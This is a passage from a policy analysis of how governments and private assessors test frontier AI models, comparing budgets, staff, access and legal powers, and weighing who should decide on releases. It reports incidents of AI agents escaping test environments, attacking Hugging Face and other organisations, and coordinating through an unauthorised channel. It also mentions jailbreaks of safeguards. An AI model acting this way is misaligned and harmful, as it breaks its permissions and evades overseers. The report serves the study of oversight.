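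Reading the records takes much longer. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents, points out in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that an agent can reach the right final answer after making a huge mistake on the way. If a laboratory gives a model ten attempts at each of five ranges with safeguards on, and ten more with them off, it produces 100 records. If a specialist needs four hours to check each one, checking them all takes 400 hours, or two weeks for a team of five. The developer then needs time to fix the problems the team found, and the team needs time to test the fixes.

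Testers can find a flaw in a model's safeguards within hours, but they need much longer to become confident that there isn't one. Fable 5 had been through thousands of hours of testing, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of its safeguards.

The developer may also change the model during the test. After its second round of tests on Mythos Preview, AISI warned that estimates of a model's abilities can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. A 30-day limit should therefore restart if the developer substitutes a much stronger version, or the public may get a different model from the one officials approved.

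### Specialist staff

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The US also has difficulty recruiting. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI, the US centre, needed money to attract experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

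Most people who take a large pay cut for a short government job will leave, and some will join companies whose models they tested. This can create a conflict of interest, as can hiring people from those companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up his equity and moved across the country to lead the US centre, but lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now also runs the centre. If past work at a frontier company disqualifies a candidate, few people with the right experience remain.

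A testing body also needs someone ministers listen to. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The US centre seems to have tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only days before the June order took both models offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The computing budget

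AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens, so testing one model on one range could use up to one billion tokens.

At the Glasswing prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a billion tokens would cost between $25,000 and $125,000. Agents read far more than they write, because the software keeps feeding them their earlier work and the results of each command. If 90% of the tokens are reading, the bill is:

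900 × $25 + 100 × $125 = $35,000

The cost grows quickly because each new range, model or safeguard setting multiplies the number of runs. The last two rows below assume that a government tests two models a year from each of the five large American developers.

| Programme | Attempts per combination | Tokens, at most | Cost at $35,000 per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 range, safeguards off | 10 | 1 billion | $35,000 |
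| 1 model, 2 ranges, safeguards off and on | 10 | 4 billion | $140,000 |
| 10 models, 5 ranges, safeguards off and on | 10 | 100 billion | $3.5 million |
| 10 models, 5 ranges, safeguards off and on | 40 | 400 billion | $14 million |

Forty attempts may be reasonable, since ten were too few to tell AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview apart. At this price, the largest programme would cost more than the US centre's annual budget.

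These figures are probably too high because some runs finish early, safeguards will stop others, and developers often charge less for text a model has already read. On AISI's hardest range, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so twelve runs cost about $2,000. But testers could easily spend the savings on longer runs, which tend to find more.

Staff will usually cost more than tokens. A hundred specialists at AISI's pay ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and offices. Someone also has to build the ranges, and the hardest one took five months.

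Developers could pay for some of the computing. Anthropic offered computing power to American testers in June. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for British work on biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. This help saves public money, but a developer could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. A government that depends on credits should at least have enough of its own money to finish a test.

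AISI also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. They are most useful for its own research and for open-weight models, which it can run itself, and less useful for closed models that stay on their developers' machines.

### Secure facilities

A laboratory has to guard against theft and contain the model it is testing. Criminals would most want to steal the version without safeguards. If the developer hosts that version and the testers connect remotely, the government doesn't have to guard a copy. But the developer might see the test questions and could train its next model on them.

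Containing a model during testing is also difficult. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left those models with internet access.

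Outside testers can contribute to the accidents they are supposed to prevent. During a July test, AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations. A government laboratory needs to check its network connections before every run, watch the model throughout and be able to stop it quickly.

Some tests also require classified information, such as how a particular weapon works. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre leads only on unclassified evaluations and must coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies. A country whose testers lack security clearance would have to leave classified tests to another agency or an ally.

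### Earlier results for comparison

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps on The Last Ones was informative mainly because the next best model had completed 16. A new institute could have measured the same average but, without earlier results for comparison, would not have known whether it was unusual.

Even the AI Security Institute's (AISI) comparisons have gaps. AISI gave newer models up to 100 million tokens on that range but gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million, so those runs don't show how the older models would have done with ten times as many. AISI could test the older models again if their developers still offered them, so an access agreement should cover old models as well as new ones.

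A government new to testing can save some work by using Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. The government would still need good tests to run, and AISI has reason to keep its hardest ones private.

### Freedom to publish

In June, the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. In November, AP wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

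AP's wording is too broad. In July the centre published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. The main gap seems to be results for new American models, which most of the centre's testing agreements cover.

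The White House's voluntary framework doesn't fill that gap. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", but the public can't tell what resulted from it.

AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers repeat it. But AISI could usually leave out the method and still publish how long its testers took to find the jailbreak and whether the developer fixed the problem.

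Transformer notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found. The centre may have found nothing, or its findings may have stayed secret, and the difference matters to a bank deciding how much to trust a new model.

### Legal power in the four places

When testing is voluntary, a developer can set conditions, delay the test or withdraw its agreement. A law could give the government power to demand access, to delay a release, or both. A country could reasonably have the first power without the second.

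#### The United Kingdom

Britain cannot compel developers to submit frontier models for testing and has no general power to block a release. A committee of MPs listed both gaps among ten weaknesses in British safeguards this autumn, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

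These are only the committee's recommendations. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, Keir Starmer's government had promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". It never introduced legislation to impose them, and neither has Andy Burnham's government so far.

The law the government is pursuing is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services, bring data centres under them and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. These measures should help hospitals and power companies defend themselves, but none of them would give AISI a right to test a model.

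In October, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Plans announced since then include more money and voluntary standards but don't address her objection.

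An MP, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can defeat or bypass human authorities in ways that seriously damage British security. The bill lacks government support and is unlikely to become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

#### Canada

Canada's earlier attempt was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have let a minister demand records, order an audit and stop a company from offering a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

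The powers Canada lost would probably have been of limited use with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 no Canadian organisation was listed as having access to the model, so a minister would have had little to shut down. The powers over records and audits might have been more useful, but Canada would still have had to enforce them against an American company that was not offering the model there.

Canada appears to have no law that lets it compel a pre-release test or block a frontier model. Experts and opposition politicians called its national AI strategy, released in June, "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). Kervin (2026) reports in *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* that Prime Minister Mark Carney named a council of researchers, executives and others in October to advise on AI.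 The council's advice could lead to a law, but the council itself can't require a developer to hand over a model.

#### The United States

The US centre also relies on agreements. It signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*) and signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

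No law requires a developer or another agency to act on the centre's findings. The US government has strong power to restrict a model through export controls, as it did in June, but only weak power to examine the model first. Officials may therefore have to choose between doing nothing and taking drastic action based on little evidence.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million. The bill passed its House committee unanimously. More money and a permanent basis would not by themselves give the centre a right to demand models.

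#### The European Union

The EU has the clearest powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can first ask a developer for documents. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

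If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers don't replace early access. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and a full evaluation could easily take longer than the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

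### The four compared

| | United Kingdom | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | AISI | The Canadian institute | The US centre | EU AI Office |
| Budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | C$50 million over five years from 2024, plus C$50 million promised in 2026 | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | No clear figure for testing alone |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Unclear | Perhaps 30 | No clear figure for testers alone |
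| Access | Voluntary, and interrupted in September | Mythos Preview for cyber defence, through the Cyber Centre | Voluntary agreements with five large developers | Legal right to demand it, though still mostly negotiated |
| Published tests of frontier models | Many | None apparent on hacking | Some, recently of Chinese models | None apparent from the AI Office |
| Can it compel a test? | No | No | No general power | Yes |
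| Can it stop a release? | No general power | No | Sometimes, through export controls | Not by licence, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |

The American staff figure is an estimate based on Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many people. AP puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, but one-ninth is slightly closer, since AISI's £66 million is $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound. Transformer's claim that AISI has almost six times the money looks too low. The gap will widen when AISI receives the extra £120 million that The Straits Times reported, though the number of years it covers is unclear.

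The EU has the strongest legal right to test a model, but it has no public record of tests like those run by Britain's AISI. Britain cannot legally require developers to hand over a model. The EU could hire testers faster than Britain could pass a law granting that power, but it would have to compete for the same few specialists.

### Private assessors inside the companies

Some private assessors now have more access than any government tester is known to have. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

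OpenAI announced agreements in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Judging by their terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic is more open than OpenAI's agreements, but OpenAI's involve more organisations, which might notice different problems.

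In November, METR showed how useful such access can be. After seeing the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it concluded that the report understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment based on internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

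AISI could not have learned this by testing a finished model. A hacking test measures what one model can do, and even a long series of tests can't show whether people or AI did the work that led to the improvement. When AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about this, they had to rely on the companies' own estimates.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their AI research. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point. A government examiner could at least show the full evidence to ministers or a parliamentary committee in private.

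Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners is also too favorable. A bank has to let examiners in, and their agency can order it to change. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and AP notes that the big AI companies can limit private evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The six-person team is also small for following a company whose research is accelerating.

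Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role remains for government testing if companies choose their own evaluators. Governments still have a role partly because they know things private assessors don't, such as which attackers are active and how poorly protected a country's hospitals are. They also have less reason to worry about whether a company will invite them to test its models again.

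### Sharing tests between countries

Smaller countries could reply that they don't each need an institute. If ten of them ran the $3.5 million programme above, they would spend $35 million on computing alone to learn much the same thing. They would also compete for the same specialists. A developer would have to trust ten laboratories with a model that has no safeguards, and a leak from any one of them would be enough to expose it.

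Countries already share testing to some extent, as Canada and Australia did when they used AISI's April test. Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

Even when countries share a test, each needs people who can interpret the results. When Canada's bank regulator described Mythos Preview to banks, it left out AISI's main caveat. A few specialists in Ottawa might have caught the omission. They could also work out what the results meant for Canadian systems, which a British laboratory has little reason to simulate.

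Relying on one laboratory would also spread its mistakes. AISI's April finding on the industrial range was out of date by May, and a second laboratory with its own access might have noticed this sooner. The second laboratory would need to check only a few of the most important results each time.

The US centre is an obvious candidate for that second laboratory, but NIST says the centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A country that wanted test results to help it regulate an American model might therefore find the centre less helpful than AISI.

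Getting access to models is the harder problem. Sharing results doesn't secure it, as the White House's September request about AISI showed. A group of countries would have more bargaining power than Britain alone, especially if it included the EU, which has a legal right to demand access. But the countries would need to agree in advance which of them may see unpublished results, and what they would do if the US government asked a developer to wait.

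## Arguments over who should decide

People who agree on how well a model hacks can still disagree about who should decide whether to release it. The proposals made in 2026 fall roughly into five overlapping arrangements, and some people back more than one. Dario Amodei, for instance, runs a company that makes its own release decisions but campaigns for laws that would take some of them away from it.

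### The company decides under its own policy

The company developing a model sees a dangerous ability first and can hold the model back the same day. Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who pick Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. President Trump also favours self-policing and praised the September accord in those terms.

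Amodei's mechanism is plausible for inexpensive practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk reports, but less so for a precaution that costs months of revenue.

The main objection is that outsiders can't check what a company says it has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it delayed in November, or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, but listed this among the risks to its business. The company waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, but it exempts safety research and decides what qualifies.

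The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. There is also some evidence that companies accept real losses. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, say in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage.

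But Altman and Brockman also complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. These statements are fairly strong evidence that company policies aren't enough, because they come from the people who hold the power, though their companies would also benefit from rules that slowed their rivals.

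### The government tests and advises, but the company decides

Britain already works this way. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants to strengthen the same arrangement in the United States. It proposes giving the US centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget, and letting it advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

The best argument against giving testers the power to block a model is that companies tell them more without it, since a developer then has little reason to hide flaws. The Atlantic Council, which wants the government to have clearer powers to restrict models, worries that companies may stop sharing information if it could trigger enforcement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that laboratories cooperate with AISI because they find it useful, and that testing by the US centre has not noticeably slowed releases.

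However, an adviser can do little when a company ignores the advice or stops asking for it. AISI lost early access to some American models in September without any change in the law. Supporters can reply that a tester who publishes results still has influence, because a bank or hospital can refuse to buy a model with a known weakness. This applies to AISI, which publishes many results, but much less to the US centre, whose recent published assessments mostly cover Chinese models.

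### The government must approve the release

In June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The rules would cover biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thought Trump's voluntary testing order should go further.

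A power to block models is weaker than a rule that every model needs approval, because it lets a developer go ahead if officials do nothing. Mowshowitz supports formal approval for the leading laboratories' biggest models, provided the procedures are hard to abuse. He thinks approval may already be necessary and eventually will be. The case for requiring it is that the public bears much of the risk of a release, so somebody who answers to the public should be able to refuse.

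Most critics worry more about officials making up the rules as they go than about the principle. When the White House stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing in April, the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson thought the decision did little immediate harm but set a worrying precedent. He argued that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. According to thezvi, such decisions also make planning impossible and invite corruption.

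Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, mocked reports that the White House might vet models. He jokingly nominated a Supreme Court justice, several internet commentators and an AI model for the vetting board, and suggested writing their names into law. The joke raises a serious question about who would be qualified to judge a model and how to choose them.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can take a model offline over hacking concerns could also threaten to do so over what the model writes about the president.

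The Atlantic Council proposes writing the limits into law. Congress would publish the criteria for restricting a model, the notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The US centre would review models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could act only on the centre's written finding. In an emergency, officials would have to show broad, ongoing harm and notify four congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

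These rules would have improved the June shutdown of Fable 5, when Anthropic received no written details of the security concern. They fit a case like Mythos Preview less well, because an unreleased model can't yet be causing broad, ongoing harm. Congress would need a different standard for blocking a launch.

Setting that standard is difficult because a high one would block good orders as well as bad ones. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would make it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a model. Anthropic had asked for a government veto in June. If Calvin is right, it later proposed one that officials could seldom use.

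### Independent assessors verify under rules set by law

Amodei's more recent proposals rely heavily on outside assessors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in September: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

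METR's investigation of that incident found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

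The September plan starts with assessors who work inside each company, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. They would check how a company trains its models as well as what the finished models can do. Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for others. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), from the Argentine outlet Infobae, objected that this step only lets others watch Anthropic, while slowing down still depended on its competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly answers that criticism.

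In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and wider measures to pace progress. Anthropic's June framework is more detailed. The Decoder reports that it would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them.

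Zvi Mowshowitz likes most of this but asks what happens when an assessor finds a problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the major laboratories already test their models and invite outsiders to test them too, and that a company could technically comply with a reporting rule while telling regulators little. He thinks the embedded evaluators have not received the full access that Amodei promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

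*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 review from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, found a similar weakness in a proposed framework for mandatory testing. The US centre would have to evaluate each model before release, but it couldn't block one, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The reviewers also questioned the plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch. They thought government assessors might be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five leading laboratories.

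Anthropic has two partial answers. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient one. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every safety rule. An assessor's written warning could then be used in court against a company that ignored it. But liability applies only after the harm has occurred, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

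The September accord has fewer of these protections. It requires an outside auditor, but it creates no common auditor appointed by the government and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore each pass their own audit but fail the other's.

### Countries agree common limits

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. In September he presented Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He argues that no country can protect itself alone from an AI system that people elsewhere have lost control of.

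10 Downing Street lists four safeguards that Burnham wants in the agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, and governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

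It would be hard to oppose any of these, partly because none of them yet specifies how capable a model may become before somebody has to stop, or who would enforce that limit. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these standards may fill some of the gaps.

The United States is the biggest obstacle to a compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", AP reports. He has also called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says Trump accepts some of the risks. Most of the leading developers are American, so a compact without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

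Trump's position is not entirely fixed. In the autumn his government set up an incident hotline with China, a small step that supporters of a wider agreement can build on. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China that would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He compares such an agreement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and says it is just at the edge of what is possible.

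Countries can act at home without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project, the research group behind a plan for international limits, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation. That would give governments experience enforcing a limit. Cooperation among companies can also raise legal problems, and Amodei says his plan would need an exemption from American antitrust law.

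Timing is another weakness. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's appeal. If AISI's February trend continued, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about sixfold in that time.

#### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

Developers need a shared way to measure models if they are to follow a common limit, and OpenAI has proposed one. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let developers pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly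 have to show that people can still monitor the model.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know which ones.

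The measure is attractive because it is available early in a model's development and has fallen over the years as models have improved. A limit on loss could stop a company before it finishes building a dangerous model. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify which safety milestone would let developers continue or who would check that they had reached it.

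Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he pointed out that loss measures only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

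His figures illustrate the problem. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with scores from an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

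If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. A limit on pre-training alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for that stage, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

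These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to track loss together with a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing companies would still be hard. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers use different training data and split text into tokens differently, both of which change the score. An independent body could remove some of these differences by giving every model the same secret text and calculating the loss per character. The body would need access to each company's models before they were finished.

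### Congress and the courts

Some critics trust neither companies nor the White House with the decision. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

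Under the bill, elected representatives would make the basic decision in public, and a company could not overrule them by amending its own policy. The main objection is that Congress would have to define a dangerous system before anyone has built one. Reason's headline reflects the fear that the definition would already cover ordinary models. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That would be easier to defend, but officials would still have to decide how much AI help to allow, given that AI already does a large share of the leading companies' research.

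On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026).

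A court can order companies to hand over internal documents, which AISI can't do. Courts also give written reasons for their decisions, and the parties can appeal. But judges can't test models themselves, and a case with appeals can take years. The suit could also discourage executives from speaking openly about danger, which would be a loss because governments still learn much of what they know from the companies.

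### The facts in dispute

One argument for leaving decisions to companies is that they have better information, which is true. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace of progress had not changed. METR needed data on unreleased models to reach its estimate that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The result surprised METR's staff, who had not expected a large acceleration.

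But a company knows much less about its rivals and about the people its model might harm. Anthropic, for example, overestimated how long OpenAI would need to match Mythos Preview on one important test. The NCSC knows more than any AI company about how poorly British networks are protected. These findings favour having outside assessors work inside the companies and report to a government that knows the likely targets.

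The need for speed is an argument for letting companies or, more surprisingly, the executive branch decide. Anthropic took six weeks from the first staff use of Mythos Preview to announcing its restriction, and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so, but passing a law to create that power is slow. This is a reason to create such powers before an emergency, with the safeguards the Atlantic Council wants.

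Everyone who might decide has bad incentives. A company earns more by releasing a model, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. Its share price rose after the November delay, but this is weak evidence of what those shareholders want. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

The US government has other motives. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, while the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the same company. thezvi wondered whether the White House refused to let European companies use Mythos for security reasons or to punish Europe, though he had no evidence of punishment. A government's bias can change with the president's mood, so it is harder to correct with a rule than a company's predictable bias towards release. That makes public criteria and a right of appeal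 more important.

A company that restricts its model on its own can give defenders a few months before downloadable models catch up, but the delay helps only if they fix their software before then. Project Glasswing's participants found flaws faster than they could get them fixed.

A limit on all American developers would last longer, but it would not cover Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the danger is manageable. The tests of Kimi K3 partly support both views, because the Chinese model was well behind the best American ones overall but completed a long simulated attack once.

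Countries without a leading developer have little influence over whether a model is restricted, though their hospitals and banks face the same attacks. What they deserve is partly a moral question, but the facts help answer it. Canada waited eight weeks for access to Mythos Preview. European companies wanted access in the spring, and according to thezvi, Anthropic was willing to grant it but the White House refused. There is no public evidence that either delay led to the autumn attacks on their governments.

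A reasonable minimum would be early warning of a dangerous model and enough of the test results to judge the threat. Burnham comes close to promising both in his safeguards, but he doesn't promise access to the model for defence. Some commentators would rather increase their country's bargaining power than rely on promises. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough suggests that Britain could do this by working with open-weight models and building many more data centres.

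### A Mythos-sized jump under each arrangement

In a hypothetical case, an American company builds a model as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview was. Staff start using it on day 0, and the company wants to launch it on day 42. Anthropic took about that long to announce Mythos Preview.

| Arrangement | Who would know before launch | Who could stop the launch | How soon | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
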